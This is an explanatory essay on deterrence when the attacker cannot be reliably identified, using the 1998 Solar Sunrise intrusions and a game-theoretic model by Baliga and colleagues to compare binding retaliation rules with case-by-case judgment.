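# Binding Rules or Case-by-Case Judgment: Retaliation When the Culprit Is Uncertain

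## The choice a defender faces when it cannot be sure who attacked

Deterrence means preventing an attack, or any other violation, by threatening punishment. The threat works on a party that expects punishment if it attacks and peace if it does not. Both expectations weaken when the defender cannot tell who attacked it, or whether anyone did. For example, hackers route their traffic through other people's computers, several insurgent factions may have had reason to plant the same bomb, and several factories may discharge into one river. A defender in this position can bind itself in advance to punish whenever certain evidence turns up, or wait for the evidence and then decide. Binding can make the threat stronger, but it also means punishing some parties that did nothing. Waiting spares some of those parties but tempts more attackers. The choice arises in military strategy, law, arms control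 and, more recently, proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence.

### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998 intruders broke into unclassified computers of the US Department of Defense. By February 25 they had compromised at least eleven military systems through a flaw in the Solaris operating system, according to the National Security Archive (2023), which published the declassified records. They planted programs to gather data and returned later to collect it. Officials code-named the episode Solar Sunrise. The timing alarmed them because some 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier were going to the Persian Gulf over Iraq's refusal to let UN weapons inspectors into several sites. Part of the intruders' traffic also ran through Emirnet, a provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few internet gateways into Iraq.

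Before investigators had found the culprits, John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, warned Clinton that a cyber war might be starting and that Iraq might be behind it, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. After about a week, he and his colleagues thought it was "probably hackers", as he told Kozaryn (1998) in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, but the overseas link kept them from being sure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 1999 briefing *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97* says officers had considered a coordinated strategic attack the worst case, terrorists or criminals possible, and hackers most likely. It calls the intrusions impossible to attribute because they passed through many machines, which hid their origin, and because legal restrictions hindered the search.

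A court-ordered wiretap helped to settle who was responsible. In *Items Proposed for Dissemination to the National Security Council*, FBI director Louis Freeh (1998) told the attorney general that agents had searched the homes of two juveniles in California on 25 February, and that the two had confessed and given information about a third person in Israel. The Californians were sixteen, and their mentor in Israel was an older teenager.

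*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), a game-theoretic study of defenders who cannot be sure who attacked them, describes the case in somewhat stronger terms than the accounts from 1998 and 1999. It says that the United States initially attributed the intrusions to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The earlier accounts support the claim that the United States suspected Iraq, but not that it had concluded Iraq was responsible. The Joint Chiefs' list of defensive actions includes sending emergency teams to repair the worst-hit sites, but doesn't mention a strike team.

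In January 1998, it might have looked sensible for the United States to bind itself to strike Iraq whenever a systematic intrusion into US military networks came through a gateway to Iraq during a military build-up. That rule would have obliged the government to strike as soon as investigators found the Emirati link, punishing Iraq for the work of three teenagers. A rule that demanded proof of who sat at the keyboard would have required no action for the three weeks it took to trace the intrusion to California. Officials who were free to judge the case waited, and they got the right answer. But waiting was risky. Had Iraq been responsible, it would have had those three weeks inside the logistics systems of the force assembling against it, and other governments would have learned how long one can attack the Pentagon before anyone is sure of the culprit.

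### What the evidence can get wrong

The *signal* is all the evidence the defender has about whether a violation occurred and who committed it at the time it must respond. After a suspected cyberattack, the signal may include the systems the intruder chose, the location of the servers and the style of the malicious code. It can mislead the defender in three ways, and Baliga and colleagues give real cases of each.

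A *false alarm* is a signal of a violation when none took place. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The hackers turned out to be working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which had hired them to simulate a Russian intrusion. Ordinary breakdowns can also cause false alarms. In the FRONTLINE interview *John Hamre* (2003), Hamre said the hardest thing about cyber disruption is telling an intentional attack from a failure of one's own systems.

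A *missed violation* is the reverse, a violation that produces no signal. The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant malfunction for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or domestic saboteurs.

In a *misidentification*, the defender blames a real violation on the wrong party. After Democratic Party files were stolen in 2016, suspicion first fell on Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone Romanian hacker. US authorities later concluded that Russian security agencies were behind the persona. Attackers can also cause such errors deliberately. US authorities hold that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a habitual suspect at the time.

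Since the signal is fallible, the defender needs to turn it into a probability. The *posterior* is the probability that a given party is guilty, given the signal. In an invented example based on a case like Solar Sunrise, an intrusion has certainly happened, and past experience makes ordinary hackers nine times as likely as Iraq to be behind it. 60% of Iraqi intrusions would run through the Emirati gateway, compared with 5% of hackers' intrusions. In 1,000 intrusions, Iraq would commit 100 and use the gateway for 60 of them, while hackers would commit 900 and use it for 45. When the defender sees that the intrusion came through the gateway, its posterior for Iraq is therefore 60 out of 105, or 57%.

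If hackers are instead ninety-nine times as likely as Iraq at the outset, the same trace through the same gateway gives a posterior probability of only 11% that Iraq was responsible. Better forensic work would help in either case, but the posterior also depends on how often each party attacks, which each party decides partly based on how the defender will respond.

### Rules, discretion and commitment

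A *rule* is a response that the defender fixes before the signal arrives and cannot freely abandon afterwards. The *trigger* is the evidence or event that sets off the response. A rule requires *commitment*, the ability to carry out a response that is no longer in the defender's interest. Under *discretion*, the defender waits for the signal and then chooses the response that looks best.

An announcement is much easier to make. In his address of 22 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy said that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the western hemisphere as a Soviet attack, "requiring a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union." Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* reprints the passage. Under this policy, the Soviet Union would answer for the missile no matter who fired it. But the speech did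 not make retaliation automatic. If a missile had been launched, perhaps on the orders of a Cuban officer acting without Moscow's authorization, Kennedy would still have had to choose between nuclear war and breaking his promise. Less than six months earlier, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had set out a strategy of controlled and flexible response, so Soviet leaders had some reason to wonder which he would choose.

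In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling examined threats that are hard to make because they tie a country to an act it might prefer to avoid when the moment arrives. Some threats are easily believed. Schelling remarked that nobody imagined Churchill had stayed up redoing his calculations before he said that the British would fight on the beaches. Other threats are "bound to look like bluffs". A threat to punish on doubtful evidence is open to this suspicion because the other side can foresee that, after an attack, someone will object that the probability of having identified the culprit is only, say, 57%. To turn the threat into a commitment, the defender needs something that will still bind it when that objection is raised, such as a law, a treaty, an order already delegated or a reputation it cannot risk losing.

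A defender may want to give up its freedom to choose because the best plan before an attack can differ from the best action after it, even when the defender has learned nothing that its plan had not allowed for. Before an attack, a policy of punishment influences what other parties will do, and the defender may decide that preventing some attacks justifies sometimes hitting an innocent party. After an attack, punishment cannot prevent what has already happened, but it can still hit the wrong party. If the posterior probability that the suspect is guilty is 57%, a strike has a 43% chance of hitting someone who did nothing, and a defender that considers only future consequences has good grounds to hold back.

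Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave this conflict its general form in economics. A policymaker who always makes the best decision for the current situation can end up with worse results than one who follows a rule, because other people anticipate those decisions and act on them in advance. For example, suppose a government wants a flood plain to stay empty but would build dams and levees if houses stood there. People will build the houses because they know the government will then protect them.

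Potential attackers can reason as the builders do. The comparison has a limit, though, because a defender still has some reasons to punish after an attack. Baliga and colleagues mention three: retaliation can disrupt an attack that is still going on, earn a reputation that discourages later ones, and satisfy a taste for vengeance. A defender under discretion will therefore punish sometimes, but only when these benefits outweigh the risk of error, since it is too late to deter the original attack.

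### When a threat deters

How much punishment does deterrence need? Four quantities are enough for a first answer. Let *g* be what a party gains by a violation and *L* the harm that punishment would do to it. Let *a* be the chance that the defender punishes the party if it violates, and *f* the chance that the defender punishes it if it complies. On average a violation then brings the party *g* − *aL*, and compliance brings it −*fL*, since even the innocent run some risk. The party has no reason to violate as long as

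*g* ≤ *L* × (*a* − *f*).

Baliga and colleagues derive the same condition, with the harm of punishment set to 1. Deterrence depends on how much more likely a party is to be punished if it attacks than if it complies. Raising the chance of punishing a party that complied weakens deterrence as much as an equal rise in the chance of punishing a violator strengthens it, because a party that will be punished anyway has less to lose by attacking.

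In a simple example, a party would gain 40 from a violation and lose 100 if punished, and the defender chooses between two standards of evidence.

| Standard | *a* | *f* | *L* × (*a* − *f*) | Average result of violating | Average result of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50 | 40 − 60 = −20 | −10 |
| Looser | 0.8 | 0.5 | 30 | 40 − 80 = −40 | −50 |

The stricter standard deters, since 50 exceeds 40. The looser one catches four violators in five instead of three, but it fails because it raises the expected harm from complying more than the expected harm from violating. Punishing more often can therefore deter less. The defender could make the looser standard deter by raising the harm from 100 to just over 133, but a party that complied would then expect to lose about 67, compared with 10 under the stricter standard.

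In the example, the looser standard raises the chance of punishment by 0.2 for a violator and by 0.4 for a party that complies, so the additional evidence it admits must turn up twice as often when the party is innocent as when it is guilty. Baliga and colleagues rule this out in their basic model by assuming that any given alarm is at least as likely when a particular party has attacked as when nobody has, and that only one party at a time has the opportunity to attack. On those assumptions, punishing more readily after an alarm cannot reduce the difference between *a* and *f*, though it may have other drawbacks.

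The perverse case is easy to construct outside the model. The culprit has every reason to remove its own traces and an imitator has every reason to plant them, so North Korean addresses may be more common in attacks that North Korea had no part in. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga warned that a vow to retaliate with overwhelming force on any signal of a Chinese attack would backfire, because anyone who wanted a war between China and the defender could stage such an attack.

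The imagined rule for Solar Sunrise fails for the same reason, even without a deliberate imitator. Once the teenagers were sending their traffic through the Emirates, the chance of an American strike on Iraq would have been close to 1 whether or not Iraq attacked, so attacking would have added almost nothing to its risk. A heavier strike would have done Iraq more harm without giving it any more reason to stay out of the Pentagon's computers.

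## Why judging each case weakens the threat

The examples so far used given numbers for *a* and *f*, the chances of punishment. Under discretion, these chances result from what the defender decides after each signal, and the defender's and attackers' decisions depend on each other. Baliga and colleagues built their model to find the equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own decisions.

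### The model

The model has one defender and *n* potential attackers. In each round, with probability *γ*, one potential attacker is picked at random and gets an opportunity to attack, which it can take or let pass. Otherwise, nobody can attack. The defender sees only a signal, which may be business as usual or one of several kinds of alarm. The probability of each signal is known for an attack by each potential attacker and for no attack. After seeing the signal, the defender punishes one suspect, several or none.

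An attacker gains *g* from an attack and loses 1 if punished. The defender loses *K* when attacked. It gains *v* from punishing a guilty party, but punishing an innocent one yields *v* − 1, which is a loss because *v* is less than 1. (Baliga and colleagues write *x* and *y* for *g* and *v*.) Each attacker knows its own *g* and the defender knows its own *v*, but the others know only how likely the various values are. *K* is at least as large as *v*, so the defender never benefits from being attacked, even if it punishes the right party.

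The posterior follows from Bayes' rule. Let *mᵢ* be the chance that party *i* attacks in a given round, *m*₀ the chance that nobody does, and *sᵢ* and *s*₀ the probabilities of the observed signal in those two cases. The posterior for party *i* is then

*βᵢ* = *mᵢsᵢ* / (*m*₁*s*₁ + … + *mₙsₙ* + *m*₀*s*₀).

The numerator is the probability that *i* attacked and produced this signal, and the denominator is the probability of the signal from any cause. If the defender punishes *i*, it receives *v* with probability *βᵢ* and *v* − 1 otherwise, for an average of *v* − (1 − *βᵢ*). It therefore punishes when *v* is greater than 1 − *βᵢ*. This *cutoff* is how much the defender must value a correct punishment before it punishes on a given signal, so the defender punishes more readily when the cutoff is lower.

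In an invented example with 1,000 rounds, two suspects, A and B, attack 250 times each, and there is no attack in the other 500 rounds. An alarm sounds after 60% of A's attacks, 20% of B's attacks and 10% of the rounds without an attack. It therefore sounds 150 times because of A, 50 times because of B and 50 times when nobody has attacked. When the alarm sounds, the posterior probability that A attacked is 150 out of 250, or 60%. The cutoff for *v* is 0.4, so a defender whose *v* is 0.42 punishes A.

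Now suppose B attacks 500 times, leaving 250 quiet rounds. The alarm sounds 150 times because of A, 100 times because of B and 25 times when nobody attacked. The posterior for A drops to 150 out of 275, about 55%, and the cutoff rises to about 0.45, so the same defender now lets A go. A has not changed its behavior, but attacking is now safer for it, which gives it a reason to attack more. Baliga and colleagues show that under discretion, whenever one attacker in their model becomes more aggressive, the others attack at least as often as before, because they can hide behind it. They cite a US National Security Agency report that Russian hackers used Iranian tools to break into organizations in the Middle East when Iran was already known for cyberattacks.

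Baliga and colleagues prove that this feedback leads to only one equilibrium, a situation in which no party could do better by changing only its own behavior. The same conditions therefore cannot support both a calm equilibrium and a violent one. After an alarm, how strongly the defender suspects each party depends on how often the parties attack relative to one another. If all of them doubled their attacks, none would become less suspect, and a smaller share of alarms would be false, so the defender would have no reason to punish less.

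### A defender that would punish a known culprit

If the defender knew who had attacked it, the posterior would be 1, the cutoff would be 0, and it would punish every time. Baliga and colleagues deliberately assume this willingness to punish a known attacker, to separate their problem from the one studied by writers on nuclear deterrence. Those writers usually assumed the attacker was known and asked whether the victim would still want to retaliate, a doubt that Kennedy's 1962 threat raised.

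Here the defender is clearly willing to punish the guilty. Greater resolve still helps, because a defender with a higher *v* will punish on weaker evidence and suffer fewer attacks. But as long as the defender minds hitting the innocent at all, an attacker can exploit the uncertainty about who is guilty, which a reputation for toughness doesn't remove.

### One attacker and one unreliable alarm

Baliga and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. A single potential attacker has an opportunity to attack in every round. An alarm sounds with probability 3/4 if it attacks and 1/4 if it does not. With only one suspect, misidentification is impossible, but false alarms and missed violations both occur. The attacker gains 1/3 from an attack. The defender gains 1/2 from a correct punishment and loses 1/2 from a wrongful one, so it is willing to punish only if the posterior probability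 of an attack is at least 50%.

If the attacker never attacked, every alarm would be false, so the defender would stop punishing, and the attacker could then attack without being punished. If the attacker always attacked, every alarm would be genuine, and the defender would punish after each one. An attack would then raise the chance of punishment from 1/4 to 3/4. The expected loss from that increase would exceed the 1/3 the attacker gains, so it would do better to stop. Each side would want to change its behavior once the other's became predictable, so both have to be unpredictable.

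In equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its strategy. If the attacker attacks with probability *p*, the probability of an attack given an alarm is 3*p*/(1 + 2*p*), which equals 1/2 when *p* is 1/4. If the defender punishes a share *r* of alarms, attacking raises the chance of punishment by *r*/2, which equals the gain of 1/3 when *r* is 2/3. Under discretion, the attacker therefore attacks in a quarter of rounds and the defender punishes two-thirds of alarms.

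In the general model, the attacker's gain and the defender's *v* vary from case to case, and each party acts when its own number is high enough. Its behavior therefore looks random to the other side, even though neither party has to randomize deliberately. The example does need to restrict the defender to punishing only after an alarm. Otherwise there would be a second equilibrium in which the attacker always attacks and the defender always punishes, whether or not there is an alarm. The attacker would have no reason to stop, since it would suffer the same punishment if it did.

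The attack rate of 1/4 depends only on the defender's payoffs and the quality of the alarm. If punishment did the attacker twice as much harm and the defender's payoffs stayed the same, the defender would punish one alarm in three instead of two in three, and the attacker would still attack in a quarter of rounds. Attacks cannot become rarer, because a defender who judges each case would then doubt its alarms too much to punish anyone, and the attacker would no longer believe the threat.

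### Inspector leadership

Game theorists studied this problem long before cyberattacks became a concern, using models called *inspection games*. In these games, an inspector checks whether another party, the inspectee, is keeping rules that it has an incentive to break. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field grew out of work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s and spread to auditing and environmental surveillance. The survey treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing. A statistician accepts some false alarms in order to miss fewer real effects. An inspector makes the same tradeoff, but faces an opponent who decides whether to break the rules and how to hide the violation.

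*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes how Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir solve their version. They first hold the probability of a false alarm fixed, while the inspector looks for the test that best catches violations and the inspectee looks for the violation that is hardest to catch. They then return to the larger game to find the inspector's best false-alarm probability and the probability that the inspectee violates.

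The example's circular reasoning appears even when inspections never err but the inspector cannot make enough of them. Von Stengel (2014) explains in *Recursive Inspection Games* that the inspector would rather save a visit if the inspectee is behaving and use it if the inspectee is cheating, while the inspectee would rather behave when the inspector comes and cheat when he stays away, so both randomize. In 1966, Michael Maschler changed the order of moves by letting the inspector commit to a randomized schedule before the inspectee acts, which game theorists call *inspector leadership*. In von Stengel's game, the leading inspector uses the same probabilities as he would without commitment, yet the inspectee obeys the law as long as any inspections remain, and the inspector is better off.

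*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies an inspector whose alarms can be false and who announces in advance which observations will trigger one. The inspectee learns the procedure and then decides whether to violate. In the simplest version of the game, the inspector picks a test with just enough false alarms to make violating no better than complying, and the inspectee complies. False alarms still harm both sides. Avenhaus and Okada say that various international safeguards systems use this leadership principle.

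A false alarm hurts both parties, so one side's loss is no longer the other's gain. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of Avenhaus and Canty's textbook *Compliance Quantified*, gives this as a reason for going beyond models in which the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. It also points out that most inspectees comply in practice, so an inspection policy has to suit them as well as those that cheat.

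### Binding the defender

The example of the single attacker can also illustrate leadership. Baliga and colleagues use it for a different purpose, so the figures for a rule here are a new calculation from their numbers. If the defender binds itself to punish slightly more than two alarms in three, an attack adds slightly more than 1/3 to the chance of punishment and brings a gain of exactly 1/3, so the attacker never attacks. The table gives the averages for 1,200 rounds.

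| | Discretion | Rule: just over 2/3 of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 300 | 0 |
| Alarms after an attack | 225 | 0 |
| False alarms | 225 | 300 |
| Correct punishments | 150 | 0 |
| Wrongful punishments | 150 | just over 200 |
| Defender's average cost per round | *K*/4 | just over 1/12 |

Under discretion, the defender's gains from correct punishments cancel its losses from wrongful ones, so its net loss equals the harm from the attacks. Under the rule, it suffers no attacks but loses 1/2 on each of about 200 punishments. The defender therefore loses less under the rule if *K* is greater than 1/3, which always holds in the model because *K* must be at least 1/2. If *K* is 1/2, the defender loses 1/8 per round under discretion and 1/12 under the rule. If *K* is 2, it loses 1/2 per round under discretion and still 1/12 under the rule.

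Every punishment under the rule falls on a party that did nothing. This is true of any rule that deters completely, because every alarm is false when nobody attacks. The share of rounds with a wrongful punishment also rises, from 1/8 under discretion to about 1/6 under the rule. It rises because more rounds have no attack, while the risk of wrongful punishment in each of those rounds is nearly the same. Under discretion the defender wrongly punishes in 150 of the 900 rounds without an attack, which is also 1/6. A party that always complied would therefore be almost no worse off under the rule.

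The rule is hard for the defender to keep. Under discretion, there is a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty after an alarm. Once the rule has deterred attacks, that probability falls to zero, and the defender knows that it would be punishing an innocent party. If it holds back for that reason, the attacker can return. Since the evidence never gives the defender a reason to retaliate, its commitment has to come entirely from whatever binds it to the rule.

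Punishing more often than necessary is wasteful. A rule that punished every alarm would also stop all attacks, but it would produce 300 wrongful punishments, and the defender would lose 1/8 per round, as much as under discretion when *K* is 1/2. A heavier punishment does not reduce attacks under discretion, but it is useful under a rule. If it doubled the harm to the attacker without changing the harm to the defender, a rule could punish just over one alarm in three and halve the number of wrongful punishments.

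In the general model, complete deterrence may be impossible because some attackers have more to gain than any punishment could take away, and in that case some of those punished are guilty. Baliga and colleagues nevertheless prove that no attacker attacks more often when the defender can commit to the best available rule than under discretion. With several kinds of alarm, the best rule may even punish some attackers less often than discretion would.

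### What the result assumes

The attacker has to know the rule and believe it. If it thought the defender would punish only half of all alarms, it would expect an attack to add 1/4 to its risk, less than the gain of 1/3, and would attack every time. A secret rule would therefore punish innocent parties without deterring anyone. Outsiders would also find it hard to check that a defender punishes two alarms in three, especially when alarms are rare. Baliga and colleagues offer a way around this by noting that the probability of punishment can be read as its intensity. The defender would then answer every alarm at slightly over two-thirds of full strength, which others could verify after a single case, although every false alarm would bring some punishment.

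Knowledge of the payoffs matters even more. Suppose the defender sets its rule for a gain of 1/3, but the true gain is 0.4. The attacker now attacks in every round. If *K* is 1, the defender loses 3/4 per round, net of the value of its correct punishments, compared with 1/4 under discretion. In equilibrium, a discretionary defender would punish four alarms in five, because more frequent attacks would have made its alarms more convincing. A rule cannot adjust in this way, so the narrow rule minimizes losses only if the defender knows its opponent very well. A defender that is unsure of the gain needs a margin of safety. Punishing every alarm would deter any gain below 1/2, but it would also lead to those 300 wrongful punishments.

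The model also counts a fixed loss to the defender for each wrongful punishment but leaves out the victim's loss of 1. Including the victim's loss raises the total loss per round to 1/4 under the rule and *K*/4 + 1/8 under discretion. The rule then does better only if *K* is greater than 1/2, and the two are equal at *K* = 1/2, the lowest permitted value.

In the model, no one who is punished hits back either. Baliga and colleagues suggest a more realistic version in which the same parties both attack and suffer attacks. A country attacked by a neighbor might blame and punish a third country, which might then retaliate, and the violence could spread. But if the third country could not tell who had hit it, the conflict might stop there.

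Suppose that each wrongful punishment in the example provokes a reply that harms the defender by a further 2.5, raising its total loss from 1/2 to 3. Under the rule, the defender then loses 1/2 per round, six times as much as before. Discretion also gets worse, because a defender that fears such replies will not punish until it is about 86% sure. The attacker can attack in two rounds out of three before the alarms become that convincing, so the defender now loses two-thirds of *K* per round under discretion. The rule is therefore better only if *K* is greater than 3/4. If attacks are less harmful than that, the defender does better to keep its discretion and tolerate them.

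## Which evidence a binding rule should punish

A defender with only one kind of alarm has to decide how often to punish when it sounds, but most defenders have several kinds. A server address is easy to fake and turns up in many attacks, whereas a piece of code that only one government's programmers use is rarer and harder to explain away. A defender that binds itself to a rule has to decide in advance which alarms will lead to punishment. Baliga and colleagues work out the best choice within their model.

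### What commitment adds to the cutoff

The best rule adds a term to the cutoff that the defender uses under discretion, which is 1 − *βᵢ*, the probability that party *i* is innocent given the signal. Slightly rearranged, the two formulas are:

Discretion: cutoff = 1 − *βᵢ*

Best rule: cutoff = 1 − *βᵢ* − *dᵢ* × (*sᵢ* − *s*₀) × *cᵢ* / *q*

As before, *sᵢ* and *s*₀ are the probabilities of the signal if *i* attacks and if nobody does, and *q* is the probability of the signal from any cause. The responsiveness *dᵢ* is how much *i*'s attack rate falls for each small increase in the risk of punishment that an attack brings. The defender's net loss from an attack by *i* is *cᵢ*, which equals *K* minus the defender's benefit from correctly punishing *i*, adjusted for any change in the number of innocent parties the defender punishes.

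The extra term is the value of the attacks that each additional punishment prevents. Under discretion, the defender leaves this term out because the attacker has already decided whether to attack.

Suppose a single potential attacker attacks in 20% of rounds, and an alarm sounds after 60% of attacks and in 10% of the other rounds. The alarm then sounds in 20% of rounds, and three in five alarms are genuine, so the cutoff under discretion is 0.4. Suppose also that each attack causes the defender a net loss of 0.6, and that adding ten percentage points to the risk from attacking would cut attacks from 20% of rounds to 18%. If the defender punishes one more alarm in a hundred, it carries out two more punishments in 1,000 rounds. The risk from attacking rises by half a percentage point, which prevents one attack in 1,000 rounds and avoids a loss of 0.6. Each extra punishment therefore avoids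 a loss of 0.3, which lowers the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.1 under the rule. A defender whose *v* is 0.2 should punish under the rule, although it would let the suspect go if it judged the case afterwards.

The result depends heavily on how many of the attacker's decisions are close calls. If nearly all its attacks gained it far more than the defender could take away, a little more risk would change almost none of its decisions. If the attacker were a tenth as responsive, the extra term would be only 0.03. The term would be zero if the alarm were equally likely with and without an attack, because punishing would then raise the risk from complying as much as the risk from attacking.

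In the model the extra term is never negative, because every alarm is at least as likely after an attack as without one, and an attack leaves the defender worse off on balance. If attacks stayed as frequent as under discretion, the defender would therefore punish at least as readily after every alarm. The attackers would respond by attacking less, and as each one cut back, the others would come under more suspicion and cut back too. So no attacker attacks more often under the best rule than under discretion, which is the first part of Baliga and colleagues' Theorem 4. The second part is that the defender punishes each attacker at least as often as under discretion after at least one signal. This follows from the first part, because an attacker whose gains haven't changed will attack less only if attacking has become riskier.

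Theorem 4 does not imply more punishment after every signal. As attacks become rarer, a larger share of alarms is false, so the posterior drops and 1 − *βᵢ* rises. For some signals, this rise is bigger than the extra term, so the defender punishes less often under the rule than under discretion.

### A middling alarm and a strong one

Baliga and colleagues construct an example in which this happens. One potential attacker can attack in half of all rounds. It would gain 1/4 from attacking in half of those rounds and 1 in the other half. The defender loses 1 from an attack, and its *v* is equally likely to be 1/5 or 3/5. There are two kinds of alarm.

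| Signal | Probability after an attack | Probability without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Middling alarm | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Strong alarm | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The middling alarm is equally likely whether or not there was an attack, so it should not change how strongly the defender suspects one.

Suppose the defender has discretion and the attacker takes every opportunity. Attacks then occur in half of all rounds, and the posterior is 50% after a middling alarm and 75% after a strong one. The cutoff for *v* is 0.5 after a middling alarm and 0.25 after a strong one, so the defender punishes after either alarm when its *v* is 3/5 and after neither when its *v* is 1/5, which means it punishes half the time after each. An attack raises the chance of a strong alarm by 1/3 and the chance of punishment by 1/6. Since 1/6 is less than the attacker's smaller gain of 1/4, the attacker takes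 every opportunity, as assumed, and neither side has a reason to change.

To prevent the attacks worth 1/4, the defender must ensure that attacking raises the chance of punishment by at least 1/4. Punishing three-quarters of strong alarms is just enough, because 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. No rule can prevent the attacks worth 1, so attacks still occur in a quarter of rounds. The posterior is now 25% after a middling alarm and 50% after a strong one. The best rule is never to punish after a middling alarm, and to punish after a strong alarm always when *v* is 3/5 and half the time when *v* is 1/5.

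Baliga and colleagues' numbers give an attack probability under this rule of 1/2 per opportunity and 1/4 per round. They report the 1/4 using the symbol that elsewhere means the chance per opportunity, but the posteriors in their appendix are consistent with 1/4 being the chance per round.

The table below shows a new calculation for 960 rounds, based on their figures. The last column adds a cruder rule, under which the defender punishes three-quarters of each kind of alarm.

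| | Discretion | Best rule | Cruder rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 480 | 240 | 240 |
| Correct punishments | 200 | 90 | 150 |
| Wrongful punishments | 120 | 90 | 270 |
| Rounds with a wrongful punishment | 12.5% | 9.4% | 28.1% |
| Share of punishments that are wrongful | 37.5% | 50% | 64% |
| Defender's average loss per round | 0.425 | 0.256 | 0.327 |

The best rule halves the number of attacks and reduces wrongful punishments by a quarter. In the earlier example with a single alarm, binding the defender made wrongful punishments more common, so binding can change their number in either direction. Half of the punishments under the best rule are mistakes, so a critic who looked only at cases that ended in punishment would think the rule less accurate than case-by-case judgment, even though it leads to fewer wrongful punishments.

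The cruder rule prevents the same attacks as the best rule but triples the number of wrongful punishments. It still leaves the defender better off than discretion does, because attacks harm the defender so much in this example. If each wrongful punishment hurt the defender much more, that advantage would disappear.

### Stronger evidence, and restraint after weak evidence

Baliga and colleagues' Proposition 7 is a more general result about which alarms the defender should rely on. It compares two alarms whose probabilities depend only on whether one particular suspect attacks. The more informative alarm is the one whose probability rises by the larger multiple when that suspect attacks. If commitment makes the defender more willing to punish after the less informative alarm, it also does so after the more informative one. If commitment makes the defender more lenient after the more informative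 alarm, it also does so after the less informative one.

Intuitively, each punishment deters more when it follows an informative alarm, while the growing share of false alarms weakens uninformative alarms the most. The proof requires all the cutoffs to be above zero, so it excludes cases in which the defender already punishes however little it values doing so. It also provides no way to rank alarms that point to different suspects, such as a Chinese server address and a piece of Russian code.

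The same three researchers used their results to advise the US government in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, published in The National Interest. They want the United States to commit itself, through declarations, treaties and standing military orders, to retaliate more than it otherwise would after clearly attributable attacks and less after ambiguous ones. Their model supports both policies, but only the tougher one needs a commitment. In the example, once the rule has reduced attacks, even a defender whose *v* is 3/5 would rather not punish on a middling alarm. But after a strong alarm, a defender whose *v* is 1/5 expects to lose 0.3 by punishing, and the rule still requires it to punish half the time.

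A government might still need to bind itself to restraint for reasons the model leaves out. In the essay's hypothetical case, Iranian operatives steal fighter-jet plans through a Chinese server, using North Korean coding techniques. The United States blames China and paralyzes its military networks, China causes blackouts around Washington, and American officials then "feel pressure to retaliate further." Officials who expect such pressure may want a rule that stops them from acting on the first ambiguous evidence. Planted evidence is another reason for restraint. If a clue turns up more often when the suspect is innocent, *sᵢ* − *s*₀ is negative and the extra term raises the cutoff, so the best rule spares suspects that the defender would want to punish.

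Commitment also affects whether new weapons and new evidence help the defender. Baliga and colleagues show that a milder weapon can weaken deterrence when the defender decides case by case, because a defender that is unsure of the culprit will be tempted to use it instead of a harsher one. The defender may do better to rule out the milder weapon in advance. They also give an example in which a new forensic clue leads to more attacks, because alarms without the clue become less convincing. A defender that can bind itself can avoid this by committing to respond as if it had never learned to look for the clue.

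### Holding governments responsible for their territory

Richard Clarke, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, and Robert Knake made one of the best-known proposals for a tougher rule in their 2010 book on cyberwar. According to Baliga and colleagues, Clarke and Knake would hold a government responsible for any cyberattack that came from its territory, whether or not it had approved the attack.

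Baliga and colleagues agree that the United States should generally be readier to retaliate, but object that this trigger treats weak evidence like strong evidence. An attack's origin on servers in Abu Dhabi or China is weak evidence of who ordered it. As a tougher policy deters more real attacks, a growing share of such signals will be false alarms.

If the United States had applied the rule hastily in Solar Sunrise, it would have punished the Emirates, whose government had nothing to do with the intrusion. Even after a perfect investigation, the rule would have required the United States to hold both Israel and itself responsible for what the three teenagers did.

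The proposal is easier to defend if the violation is a government's failure to police its own networks. The origin of an attack is at least some evidence of that failure, and a government that expects punishment for it has a reason to look for hackers at home. Sklerov's *Responding to International Cyber Attacks as Acts of War* takes a related approach that would hold states responsible for failing to act against non-state attackers. A refusal to help investigators could be a better trigger for retaliation, because it separates guilty governments from innocent ones better than the attack's origin does. Even a careful government will sometimes have hackers on its territory, but it can choose whether to help investigators.

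### The most deterrable adversary

The US Department of Defense's 2018 cyber strategy concentrated on China and Russia. Baliga and colleagues think a defender should instead direct its extra threats at the adversaries it can most easily deter. An adversary may be easy to deter because its attacks are easy to attribute, for instance if its technology is limited and nobody imitates it. Or it may respond strongly to a small increase in risk, perhaps because its own networks are vulnerable or its domestic politics make retaliation more damaging.

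Changing one number in the example shows why overall aggressiveness is a poor guide. The smaller gain is 1/4. If it were below 1/6, the attacker would pass up the smaller opportunities even under discretion. If it were above 1/3, the attacker would take them even if every strong alarm were punished. Commitment prevents attacks only when the smaller gain lies between these two figures. The opportunities worth 1 make the attacker look most aggressive, but the rule has no effect on them.

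Deterring a minor adversary can also help deter a major one, which then has fewer others to hide behind. This effect always helps the defender under discretion, but it is less reliable under commitment because the defender adjusts its threats to each party. Suppose one attacker becomes more aggressive and the defender prepares to punish it more readily. An attack by anyone else is now more likely to make the defender punish the wrong party, so the defender gains more from preventing one. It may then toughen its threats against the others as well, which removes some of the cover they would have gained from the first attacker's aggression.

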